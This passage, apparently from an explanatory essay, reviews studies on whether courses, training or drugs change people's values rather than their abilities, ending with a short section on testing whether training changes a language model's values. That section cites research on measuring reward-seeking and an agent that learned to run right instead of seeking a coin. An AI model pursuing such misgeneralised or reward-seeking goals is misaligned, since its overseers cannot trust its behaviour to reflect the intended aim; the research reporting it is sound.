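Giani compared people who enrolled at different times and did not follow anyone from one year to the next. For example, one cousin might enroll under the old system and another five years later under the new one. If the younger cousin cares more about status, university may have changed what she wanted or influenced a value that was still unsettled. In either case, she need not have once held her older cousin's values and lost them.

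### One course and one instructor

If years of study can make students care more about money, a single economics course might make them slightly more selfish. Economics textbooks often assume that people care only about their own gain, and students might come to see this as normal. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does studying economics make you selfish?* by following University of Massachusetts Amherst students in four intermediate microeconomics courses and, for comparison, a nutrition course.

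At the start and end of the term, 207 students answered questions about policy, played games for real money that measured their selfishness, and guessed how selfish other players would be. The economics students began the term slightly less generous than the nutrition students and much more favourable to markets, but the two groups changed in similar ways over the term. Studying economics had no discernible effect on students' selfishness or their beliefs about other people's selfishness, whatever the content of the course. The one possible exception was immigration policy, where economics students became less opposed to a highly restrictive position.

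Giving money to a stranger one will never meet is better evidence about final goals than most surveys provide, because it requires a sacrifice that ticking "essential" beside "helping others" does not. A student might still give out of habit, or because she thinks the researchers expect it.

But a study of this size could miss a small effect. If the students had split evenly between the two groups, and the change in generosity over the term varied between students by one standard deviation, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.27 standard deviations. That is nearly three times the effect of business and economics on how much American students valued helping others. The course was also at intermediate level, so most of the economics students had presumably already read about self-interested people in their textbooks. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish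 and conservative?*, suggests that one course may not influence students deeply enough, or that students understand that economics isn't only about self-interest.

Politicians in several American states worry more about who teaches. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, studied a large state university where 61 percent of students called themselves liberal early in their studies and 69 percent did so later. This shift happened in every subject. Liberal students also took more courses from Democratic instructors, especially once they could choose their own courses. Students who became more liberal during college began taking more of these courses afterwards, so part of the correlation between having Democratic instructors and becoming more liberal comes from students' politics affecting their course choices.

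To avoid this mistake, Baum and colleagues compared students who took the same course with different instructors. They matched students and instructors to voter registration records. Taking 3.2 more courses with Democratic instructors lowered a student's chance of being a Democrat at the end of college by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out an increase of more than about half a percentage point.

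Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer found that humanities and social science students move further left in departments with more left-wing staff. They compared whole departments, which may differ in the courses they offer and the books they assign. Baum and colleagues' results are compatible with this finding because they compared instructors teaching the same course, a method that can't show the effect of choosing one subject over another. In descriptions of about 435,000 classes, Baum and colleagues found that Democratic instructors didn't include liberal topics more often than others who taught the same course. An instructor's party may matter little if the department has already decided most of what students will read.

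Of these measures, party registration is also the least direct indicator of a person's final goals. A student can change parties because she has learned something about taxes or dislikes a candidate, while her final goals stay the same. A lifelong Democrat could also come to care much more about money, or about strangers, without changing her registration.

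## Experiments with lessons and mental training

Students who choose their own courses may differ from other students before the first class, as those who sought out Democratic instructors did. Researchers can remove this selection effect by assigning the lessons themselves. Their experiments are much shorter than a degree, and some last an hour, but they give better evidence that the lesson caused the change. Several recorded what people bought or gave up as well as their survey answers.

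### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Three philosophers who disagreed about whether ethics classes affect behaviour tested the question together. Peter Singer, well known for arguing against eating meat, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. In earlier research, philosophy professors had condemned meat-eating much more often than other professors but reported eating about as much meat.

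In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. They read a ten-page article in which James Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering that modern meat production causes. The other groups read an essay in which Singer argues that people should give money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. Every group discussed its reading for fifty minutes and received a link to an optional video. The charity groups make a better comparison than students with no class would, because they also studied ethics.

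Students couldn't have known in advance which groups would cover which topic. In the spring term, the researchers also filled paired groups at the same rate, which made the assignment nearly random. They couldn't do this in the autumn.

The researchers then obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, because cheaper ones were mostly snacks and drinks. Before the class, 52 percent of these larger purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 percent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent among those who had studied charity. Many students cut back a little, and the researchers found only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian.

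A second measure showed no effect. All the students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10 percent of those who used it bought a meal without meat. But two thirds never used the voucher, so a difference of up to about six percentage points could have gone undetected.

### Film, argument and discussion

The optional video included footage from factory farms, and a third of the students in the meat groups said they had watched all of it. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a test of whether the video had caused the change. Another 730 students read and discussed Rachels's article, and about half of them also watched the video in class. The researchers compared these students' purchases with those of 226 students who weren't taking any of the courses.

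| Group | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Larger purchases containing meat | All purchases containing meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, discussion and film | 35% before, 51% after | 51% before, 37% after | 30% before, 21% after |
| Reading and discussion | 37% before, 56% after | 50% before, 47% after | 30% before, 25% after |
| None of these | Not asked | 52% before, 53% after | 31% before, 30% after |

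The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. It also didn't make them more willing to promise, anonymously, to avoid factory-farmed meat for the next 24 hours. In the groups that saw the film, 36 percent made the promise, compared with 41 percent in the others.

The purchases are harder to interpret, because the researchers could get records for only 113 of the 730 students. Meat purchases fell most in the groups that saw the film. In the groups that didn't see it, the fall in larger purchases could easily be due to chance, and the fall in all purchases was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Schwitzgebel and his colleagues conclude that students can change what they buy without seeing the film, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they can change their opinions without it.

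No group read the article without discussing it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Rachels's argument from the effect of hearing what classmates thought. Classmates probably had some influence on the promises. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would make the promise, which seemed to encourage others. The share of students who promised ranged from 5 percent in one group to 79 percent in another.

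The teaching assistants' own diets seem to have mattered less. In the first experiment, all of those teaching the meat class were vegetarian. In the second, most were not. Meat purchases there fell from 28 to 23 percent among students with non-vegetarian teachers and from 30 to 23 percent among students with vegetarian ones.

The effect in the first experiment lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading in the available records. The pandemic prevented the researchers from following the second group of students for a year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and on health. The share of those students' meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. But in a record of more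 than 100,000 meals, students who had learned about meat and climate change ate 5.6 percentage points less meat, with no sign of a reversal over three years.

### Why a student might buy less meat

A student who stops buying burgers after this class may have the same final goals as before. Rachels both describes how farms treat animals and argues that the treatment is wrong. A student who cared about animals but didn't know what happens to pigs has learned that buying bacon works against a goal she already had. A student who never cared about pigs and now wants them not to suffer, for their own sake, has gained a final goal. A student who already cared about both pigs and bacon may have changed how much weight she gives each.

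Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two more explanations. A student may have thought for years that eating meat was wrong and only now decided what to order instead. Or she may find ham less appetising than before, without any change in her beliefs or plans.

Students' opinions don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because they predicted purchases poorly. In the first experiment, the correlation between thinking that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical and the share of purchases containing meat was only −0.13, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In the second, students who called it unethical bought meat in 35 percent of their larger purchases, compared with 50 percent for the other students. So we can't assume that the students whose opinions changed were the same ones who changed what they bought.

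A better experiment would give all the students the same facts about farms but only half of them the moral argument. If both halves cut back equally, the facts were probably enough, and the students must already have had some reason to care about them. If only the half that got the argument cut back, their values may have changed. But the argument may instead have shown them what they were already committed to, for instance if they had always objected to people kicking dogs.

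The charity class also shows that a moral argument may not move people towards its conclusion. Students who read Singer's case against luxuries were 0.25 standard deviations less inclined to say they would avoid spending large amounts on them than students who read about meat. They may have resented the challenge. They may also have come to understand the question differently, because Singer counts spending $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury, and someone who had planned to avoid yachts might not plan to avoid restaurants. This would be response shift, and the students' plans could have remained unchanged.

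### Schooling and consistent choices

The meat class was meant to change students' moral views. Testing whether people can become more capable without changing what they want requires lessons that improve general abilities. The economist Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and three colleagues came closer to such a test by paying for girls in Malawi to attend secondary school, in an experiment published in 2018. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the experiment in *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*.

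In 2012, the researchers randomly selected classes of girls at 33 public schools and offered them a year's tuition and a cash allowance, worth about $70 per student. Four years later, they tested the decision-making of young women who had been in ninth or tenth grade at the time, from a sample of 2,812. The women made choices about money, some involving risk and others involving payments at different dates.

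The researchers scored these choices for consistency. Suppose a woman chooses two medium payments over a small payment now and a large one next year, but later picks the other option when offered the same choice. Unless she likes the two options equally, or her wishes changed in between, at least one of her choices didn't serve her preferences. The score measures how well someone pursues her preferences, whatever they are, so a woman who always takes the money now can score as well as one who always waits.

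Among women who had been in ninth grade, the offer raised the score by 3.3 percentage points for choices involving risk and 3.1 points for choices involving time, about 4 percent in each case. It had also made them 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass a national exam. Women who had been in tenth grade received the same support, but it had no effect on their scores and did not improve their education. This suggests that the ninth graders gained from the schooling and not simply from having more money.

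It is harder to tell whether the schooling also changed what the women wanted. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record plans for their experiments, lists both rationality and preferences as outcomes. According to J-PAL, changes in the women's economic preferences, cognitive abilities and personality together explained only about a third of the improvement in their decisions. Most of the gain in consistency therefore didn't come from any change in preferences that the researchers measured. But preferences could have changed without affecting consistency. For example, a woman who switched from always taking the money now to always waiting would get the same consistency score.

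Becoming consistent can also require a change of preferences. Omohundro's traveller could stop driving in circles only by giving up a preference. Similarly, some of the women in Malawi may have had no settled view of how much next year's money mattered compared with this month's before their extra schooling. If so, schooling helped them form a preference as well as act on it.

### Training children to imagine the future

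In *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, the economists Alan and Ertac (2017) trained a narrower ability. Their lessons gave children of about nine in Istanbul practice in imagining how they would later feel about what they did now. In one story, a girl called Zeynep wants a bicycle but keeps seeing other things to buy. A time machine shows her one future in which she saved for the bicycle and another in which she didn't. The children discussed how she would feel in each, then built their own time machine and pretended to visit dates that mattered to them, such as the day they would get their school reports.

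The lessons took at least two hours a week for eight weeks. Alan and Ertac randomly divided 37 schools into 15 that started at once, 10 that started the following term and 12 that never had the lessons. They then let the children choose between real toys and other small gifts now or more of them later, for example two gifts today or a larger number in a week. Shortly after the lessons, the trained children needed on average 0.82 fewer gifts than the others to agree to wait, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations.

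In a later test, each child chose how many of five tokens to spend that day and how many to save for the next week, when the saved tokens would grow by a quarter. Untrained children spent about two tokens that day, and trained children spent 23 percent fewer. The difference remained when the children chose anonymously, up to a year after the lessons.

Almost three years after the first lessons, Alan and Ertac tracked down 63 percent of the children in middle school. When choosing between today and two weeks later, the trained children still spent fewer tokens today, by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect seemed to have lasted only among children whose teachers had originally rated them as academically strong.

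The lessons made the children's choices more patient, but in a separate game, trained children were no more or less willing than the others to gamble their tokens. Trained children were also about 10 percentage points less likely to get a low grade for behaviour at school. Alan and Ertac attribute this to patience, but the teachers who gave the grades had also taught the lessons and may have seen the children differently afterwards.

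### Is patience a value?

A child who learns to wait may be pursuing the same goal more effectively. Suppose a toy is worth 10 to her whenever she gets it, but she has trouble picturing next week and expects toys she gets then to be worth only 6 each. She takes two toys today, worth 20, over three next week, which she expects to be worth 18. After the lessons, she pictures next week better and expects each toy to be worth 9, or 27 for all three, so she waits. Her goal is the same, but she has become more capable because she predicts more accurately what future toys will be worth to her.

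Suppose instead that she could always picture next week perfectly but cared only 60 percent as much about her enjoyment then as today. Three toys next week again count as 18. If the lessons raise that 60 percent to 90, the toys count as 27 and she waits. This time her values have changed, because she gives more weight to her later enjoyment. Her choices are the same in both stories, so offering her toys can't show which is true.

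To test whether the lessons improve children's foresight or change the weight they give to later rewards, researchers could ask children how much they expect to enjoy a toy next week, then ask how much they enjoy it once they have it. If the lessons improve foresight, trained children should make more accurate predictions than untrained children. If both groups predict equally well but the trained children still wait more often, the lessons have probably changed the weight they give to later rewards.

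The lessons could also have given the children a new final goal. Alan and Ertac point out that a child might come to admire patience and want to be a patient person. She would then get some satisfaction from the waiting itself. However, the lessons also considered the choice not to wait. In one story, one of two twin sisters would rather have something now than something better later, and the class discussed the possibility that she wouldn't regret it. Alan and Ertac say they can't claim that the children's underlying preferences about time changed.

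The lessons are based partly on a theory that Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan published in 1997, which says that people can learn to make future pleasures seem less remote. Becker and Stigler had earlier explained Bill's growing love of music as a gain in skill with no change of taste. In the later theory, becoming better at imagining the future leads a person to give it more weight. For a child who takes the lessons, "better foresight" and "new values" could therefore describe the same change.

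Lessons in patience usually have smaller effects than this. *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?* (Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch, 2022) combined nine randomised experiments, including the one in Istanbul, and found an average effect of 0.081 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. Most of the courses taught older students or adults about money, but the effects were larger in younger groups.

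To compare ages directly, the economists ran an experiment with 1,217 self-employed people aged 16 to 82 in rural Uganda. In half of the 108 villages, they offered a one-day course on managing money that stressed the benefits of saving and waiting. Fifteen months later, young people offered the course made more patient choices than those in the other villages, but older adults offered it did not. In a later version of the paper, Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023) report that the course also affected how the young people saved.

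This age difference could mean that adults' values are harder to change, or that adults already had a fair idea of what next year would be like and so had less to learn from the course. By itself, it doesn't show which of the two stories about the child is right.

### Lessons that aim to teach values

*The effect of values education on students' attitudes toward values* (Erbaş and Kiraz Karabulut, 2026) found that lessons in honesty, respect and other values had a very large effect, compared with the modest effects of an hour on meat or eight weeks on patience. It combined the results of 62 comparisons from graduate theses in Türkiye, where the national curriculum includes values such as justice, honesty, patience and patriotism. In each comparison, one group of students had special lessons in values and another didn't, and both answered questions about their attitudes before and after.

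The average effect was 1.55 standard deviations, more than five times the first effect on patience in Istanbul and about fifteen times the effect of studying business on how much American students valued helping others. If students' scores follow a bell curve, the typical student who had the lessons scored higher than about 94 percent of those who hadn't. Erbaş and Kiraz Karabulut cite earlier reviews of character education that found only small effects.

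Much of the gap may come from how the outcome was measured. A child who has spent weeks hearing that honesty matters knows which answer adults want on a questionnaire about it. She may give it and still copy her friend's homework. Response shift is also possible, meaning that she now defines honesty differently, for instance by counting keeping a promise as part of it.

If most children already agree that honesty is good, their scores will be close together, and a small rise will look large in standard deviations. For example, if scores on a 100-point questionnaire have a standard deviation of 5 points, a rise of 8 points would be 1.6 standard deviations, even though it might come from ticking "strongly agree" instead of "agree" on a few questions.

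Most of the groups were also small. In 36 of the 62 comparisons, 24 or fewer students had the lessons, so one enthusiastic teacher could affect the whole result. The rules for including a thesis didn't require random assignment. Students in the other group had no special values lessons, so they didn't provide the kind of check that the charity class did in California. Only one comparison favoured the students without the lessons, and it was among the largest, with 90 students in one group and 84 in the other.

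The lessons may well still have made some of the children more honest, which a researcher could test by seeing whether they return extra change at the school canteen. Questionnaires can also miss a change. When Alan and Ertac asked their former pupils in middle school about their self-control and how much they thought about the future, the trained children answered no differently from the others, although they were still more willing to wait for their gifts.

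## Drugs, brain stimulation and the dispute over enhancement

A lesson can change someone's goals only through what she hears, thinks about or practises, whereas a drug can act on her brain directly. Philosophers disagree about how people would behave if drugs or other technology made them much better at thinking. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, fear that people would gain power without gaining better motives.

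Persson and Savulescu argue that harming people is easier than helping them. A driver could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but may never get the chance to save as many. Science puts destructive weapons within reach of more and more people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science. They therefore want research into "moral bioenhancement", meaning drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They don't want to stop cognitive enhancement in the meantime, because scientists may need it to find those methods.

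Harris (2010) had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Harris thinks better reasoning is one of the few reliable ways to improve conduct, along with upbringing and education. For example, hostility towards a racial group, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs about the group or on reckless generalisation from a few cases, and reasoning can correct both. Harris adds that faster science would bring vaccines and other protection against the dangers that Persson and Savulescu describe.

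### What each side assumes about thinking and wanting

Persson and Savulescu treat knowing what is good and wanting to do it as largely separate, much as Hume did. They agree that people can learn that racism is false, but say this doesn't remove every hostile reaction to outsiders. They point to the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also think people have improved very little morally since Socrates, compared with how far technology has advanced. Their fear therefore depends on the assumption that people can become more capable while their motives stay the same.

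Harris thinks many of our wants depend on our beliefs. But a want that disappears when a belief changes may never have been a final goal. Suppose an employer refuses to hire people from a certain group because he thinks they steal. If he learns that they don't, he may start hiring them, but he wanted honest staff all along. If he actually refuses because he dislikes them, he loses his excuse but still dislikes them. So Harris could be right that better thinking improves conduct, even if it doesn't change final goals. Harris also admits that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should, which is the problem that worries Persson and Savulescu.

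*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, points out that a drug might alter an emotion directly even if the emotion rests on a belief. For example, a sedative can calm an angry man who still believes that his neighbour cheated him. If drugs can work this way, a drug that people take to think better might also change what they want, without any reasoning on their part.

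In a public debate in Belgrade, published as *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015), Harris and Savulescu both approve of giving Ritalin to children with attention deficit disorder. Savulescu calls it partly a moral enhancer, because it helps children control their impulses and do what they know is right. Harris values it more as a cognitive enhancer, because it helps them concentrate and succeed at school. If they are both right, the same pill affects both thinking and motivation.

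### Working harder for the same money

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, slows the brain's reabsorption of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Dopamine helps people hold information in mind and learn from rewards. It also affects how much a reward attracts them and how much the effort required deters them. A student who gets better marks on methylphenidate may therefore have become more able, more willing to work, or both.

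In *Dopamine promotes cognitive effort by biasing the benefits versus costs* (2020), Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues studied people's willingness to make a mental effort. According to Brown University's *With Ritalin and similar medications, the brain focuses on benefits* (2020), 50 healthy adults chose between easier tests and harder ones that paid more. Each took part three times, once after a placebo, once after methylphenidate and once after sulpiride, a drug that can raise dopamine at low doses. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which pill was given each time.

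Both drugs made people more willing to do hard mental work for money, especially those whose brains produced dopamine slowly. Michael Frank, one of the study's senior authors, says the change in motivation is separate from any change in ability.

Suppose a student can earn €5 for an easy test or €8 for a hard one, and the extra effort of the hard test seems as bad to her as losing €4. She takes the easy test, because €3 more isn't worth the extra effort. A drug could change her choice by making that effort seem only as bad as losing €2, or by making the extra money 50% more attractive, so that €3 counts as €4.50. Frank describes both kinds of change. However, Walton and Bouret (2019) argue in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* that across many studies dopamine mainly tracks future reward and responds less to expected effort, which would favour the second explanation.

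Either way, the student now gives money more weight relative to ease. If she wants both for their own sake, her values have changed while the drug lasts. But her dislike of effort may partly be a prediction that the test will be unpleasant. If the drug makes the test less unpleasant, her new prediction is correct and she still wants a pleasant afternoon as much as before. Her choice of test can't distinguish these explanations, just as a child's choice of toys couldn't.

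A drug may even make dull work interesting. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a research review, mentions an experiment in which methylphenidate increased students' self-rated interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. If Kate had taken it before her statistics classes, she might have enjoyed them more. To find out whether she had gained a lasting goal, we would have to ask her a month after her last pill whether she still wanted to do statistics when nobody required it.

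### Willingness without ability

Methylphenidate can improve some kinds of learning as well as willingness to work. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 100 people learn by trial and error which of three buttons to press for each picture. They learned more accurately on methylphenidate than on a placebo. They also learned, without being asked to, how much effort the harder sets of pictures took, and the drug weakened this learning. The drug therefore made people more capable and changed how they valued effort, a combination that neither side of the philosophical dispute had made central to its argument.

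Sulpiride made people less accurate in the same experiment, although it had made people more willing to do hard mental work in the 2020 study. So a drug can apparently make someone more willing to do a task but worse at it.

Something similar may happen with the drugs that students take to study. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults a placebo and three such drugs: methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil. On each of four days, at least a week apart, the volunteers took one of the pills and solved puzzles in which they had to pack a bag with the most valuable set of items that stayed within a weight limit. These puzzles resemble everyday problems such as planning a delivery route, because the number of possible combinations quickly becomes too large to check one by one.

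The volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. But the bags they packed on the drugs were worth slightly less on average. They also worked longer on the drugs, and on methylphenidate they spent almost as much time on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They moved items in and out of the bag more often on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, but each move added less value. People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa.

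Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increased motivation but made people search less systematically. The extra time is weaker evidence of motivation than the choices in the 2020 experiment, because someone who searches haphazardly will take longer even if she is no keener to succeed. Still, the students usually expect the drugs to make them more capable without changing their motives, whereas in this experiment the drugs didn't make people more capable and may have changed their motives.

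These drugs generally have small benefits for healthy people. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a combined analysis of randomised trials in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but didn't significantly improve attention or executive function, which includes planning and self-control. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that the benefits of amphetamine and methylphenidate for learning appear mainly when researchers test people after a delay. Because these drugs don't produce a large increase in ability, we can't use them to find out how such an increase would affect someone's goals.

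Brain stimulation can also improve one ability while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh passed a weak electric current through people's scalps. Stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made them less automatic in using it. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. Describing people as "more capable" after such treatment may therefore be too simple.

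In the Belgrade debate, Savulescu suggested that electrical stimulation might help children learn moral skills as well as arithmetic. The experiment with numbers gives no evidence about that.

### The price of a stranger's pain

When Persson and Savulescu worry about motives, they mean altruism, not willingness to do a harder test for €3. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) measured altruism more directly. Healthy volunteers chose how many mildly painful electric shocks to deliver for various sums of money. They always got the money themselves, but the shocks went sometimes to them and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. Each volunteer made 172 choices, knowing that one would be carried out at the end.

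Crockett and colleagues described the choices with a formula. Leaving out its allowance for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the value of an option with more money and more shocks is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. The number κ (kappa) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher κ means that the person gives more weight to avoiding shocks. Suppose we count money in pounds. Someone with a κ of 0.25 would accept one extra shock for anything over about 33p, because 0.75 × 0.33 is about 0.25. If κ rose to 0.4, she would want about 67p. Each volunteer had one κ for shocks to herself and another for shocks to the stranger.

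People on a placebo gave up about 10p more per shock to protect a stranger than to protect themselves. In one experiment, 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Those on levodopa were not significantly more reluctant to shock the stranger than themselves, and they chose to give the stranger about ten more shocks in total than the placebo group did.

The evidence for this effect is fairly weak (p = 0.040). Crockett and colleagues found that levodopa significantly changed the difference between people's reluctance to hurt themselves and their reluctance to hurt the stranger, but didn't significantly change either one separately. If the effect is real, it looks like a change in values, because the volunteers gave up less of their own money to spare someone they would never meet, and no one would find out what they had chosen.

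Crockett and colleagues suggest a different explanation. We can feel how much a shock hurts us but have to guess how much it hurts a stranger, so we may avoid shocking the stranger in case it hurts more than we think. If levodopa made people more certain about the stranger's pain, they might have become less cautious without caring any less about the stranger. Researchers could test this by telling volunteers exactly how the stranger had rated each shock. If levodopa still reduced their extra concern, uncertainty about the pain couldn't be the whole explanation.

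A separate experiment with 89 people tested citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of another brain chemical, serotonin. It had a stronger effect, raising the average price people put on a shock from 35p to 60p when the shock was for them and from 44p to 73p when it was for the stranger. The drug didn't change how much pain people could bear, so they weren't simply feeling the shocks more.

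Citalopram made people less willing to hurt strangers for money, an effect Persson and Savulescu might welcome. But it also made people more protective of themselves by the same amount, so it doesn't seem to have made them more altruistic. Harris, debating Savulescu, worried that drugs against violence might stop a mother from fighting off her child's attacker. A general reluctance to cause pain could have that effect, but the experiment didn't test this because it gave no one a good reason to cause pain.

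Neither drug is a cognitive enhancer, and the experiments didn't test whether the drugs improved people's thinking. The volunteers took a single dose and made their choices when its effect was strongest, so they may have returned to their old prices by the next day.

### Gambling on prescription

Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, and some patients take levodopa or dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, for years. Doctors prescribe these drugs to help patients move, but the drugs also affect motivation. According to *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a review of research on dopamine, dopamine medication makes Parkinson's patients less inclined to avoid demanding mental tasks, even when there is no reward.

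In some patients, the change is much more harmful. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* notes that people with Parkinson's disease are typically cautious, industrious and uninterested in novelty, so their doctors may not have expected them to become addicted to gambling. MDedge reported how common such problems were in a study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues. The table compares patients who were taking a dopamine agonist with those who weren't.

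| Current problem | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

Both groups had the disease, so the disease alone can't explain the difference. But doctors chose who got an agonist, which could create a selection effect. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* lists falling ill at a young age, a history of addiction and a taste for novelty as risk factors for gambling among patients. If doctors gave agonists more often to younger patients, those patients might have gambled more even without the drug.

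Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018) reduced this uncertainty by following patients over time in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. After five years, 51.5 percent of patients who had ever taken an agonist had experienced at least one such disorder, compared with 12.4 percent of those who had never taken one, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson's patients taking dopamine agonists*. These figures are higher than Weintraub's partly because they include patients who had already recovered.

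Corvol and colleagues also found more disorders among patients who had taken the drugs at higher doses or for longer, and the disorders gradually disappeared when patients stopped. A difference between the groups before treatment would not explain that recovery. The researchers found no strong link between the disorders and levodopa, although levodopa also raises dopamine, so we can't assume that every drug that acts on dopamine affects motives in the same way.

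If a drug leads a retired teacher to start losing her savings at a casino, it may have given her a new final goal. She may want the thrill of gambling for its own sake, which she never did before. But she may also hate what she is doing and be unable to stop. By Callard's standard, she then doesn't value gambling, because she doesn't believe it is good. In that case, the drug has given her a desire that overrides her values without replacing them.

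Researchers could investigate this by offering such patients a chance to ban themselves from casinos. If the teacher signs up eagerly and is grateful when the staff turn her away, she still has her old priorities. If she sees nothing wrong with how she spends her money and refuses the ban, the drug may have changed her values. Either way, she would count as a case of compulsive gambling in the published rates.

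Like the student with the concentration pill, the teacher couldn't refuse a change she didn't foresee. She took the drug to walk more easily and had no reason to think it would make her want to gamble.

### Minds far beyond ours

We can infer little about a person whose intelligence has multiplied from drugs that barely improve memory. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that such "radical" enhancement would change our values dramatically. Davies (2017) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*.

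Agar expects radically enhanced people to enjoy subtler and more demanding activities and to lose patience with the ones they enjoy now. Suppose a woman enhances her mind and her husband doesn't. The crosswords and films they shared would bore her, and he might come to seem like a child to her. She could still love him, but not as an equal. If they both enhanced their minds, Agar thinks their interests would probably diverge and they would drift apart.

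She might try to protect the marriage by resolving in advance to stay close to her old life. Agar thinks this would fail, because after the enhancement she would care less about keeping those connections. Like Southan's agent that drops a goal, she would no longer have the concern that made the loss seem bad. Agar therefore thinks she has good reason to refuse the enhancement, even if she would be happy with the result. He compares this to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless copies. The copies are content, but it would still be a mistake to become one.

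Davies agrees that we can have reason to resist a change that our later selves would welcome, but doesn't think this depends on keeping typically human values. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though a ruthless capitalist's values are typically human. For Davies, her reason to resist depends on how much she cares about the values she would lose, so someone who cares little about her present relationships, or dislikes who she is, has less reason to refuse the change.

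Davies also doubts Agar's prediction. A music lover might tire of Bach after enhancement and move on to music too complex for us to imagine, but she would probably still love music. If her marriage was built on that love, and her husband enhanced his mind too, they could go to concerts of the new music together. Very intelligent people can also enjoy simple things. And when one partner develops dementia, the couple's relationship changes greatly without necessarily losing its value.

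The dementia example only partly supports Davies. It shows that a marriage can survive a large gap in ability, but the healthy partner's mind hasn't changed, and Agar is worried about a partner whose mind has been enhanced. The music example depends on how we describe what the woman wants. If she wants beautiful music, the new concerts serve the same goal better, but if she loves Bach's music in particular, she has lost something. Davies argues that someone who loves her husband won't leave him because another man would be better company, and the woman could be attached to the St Matthew Passion in the same way.

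Davies concludes that Agar's argument should make many of us hesitate but gives no general reason to refuse. Since nobody has undergone such an enhancement, Davies and Agar both rely on comparisons with ordinary changes of taste, which may not hold for a mind that different from ours.

Enhancement might instead help people keep what they value now. Davies mentions several philosophers who defend it on these grounds, including Allen Buchanan, who points out that our surroundings are changing anyway. Suppose a translator loves her work but is losing it to software that translates faster and better. A drug or implant that improved her translations enough to compete would let her keep working. If she refused every enhancement, she could lose the career she has built her life around.

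But the enhancement that lets her compete may also make translation too easy to interest her, as Agar would predict. She would then keep her job but lose her reason for wanting it. If she refuses the enhancement and loses the job, her values may survive, and she may go on loving translation for the rest of her life.

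## Whether training a language model in new skills changes its values

Developers can test whether a round of training changed a language model's values by keeping a copy from before the training and asking both versions the same questions. Nobody can run a similar test on a person by multiplying her intelligence and then checking whether her goals have changed. The two versions of the model were identical before the training, so a selection effect can't explain a difference between them, and the test doesn't rely on memories of earlier preferences.

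To find out what a model values, researchers usually look for choices it makes consistently across many questions and tasks. Suppose a model says it would save a child rather than a painting from a fire, but picks the painting when the two options swap places. Its answers depend on the order of the options, so we can't say that it values either one more.

Consistent behaviour can also mislead us about a program's goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded in a game for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, both goals led to the same behaviour.

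### Asking models to choose

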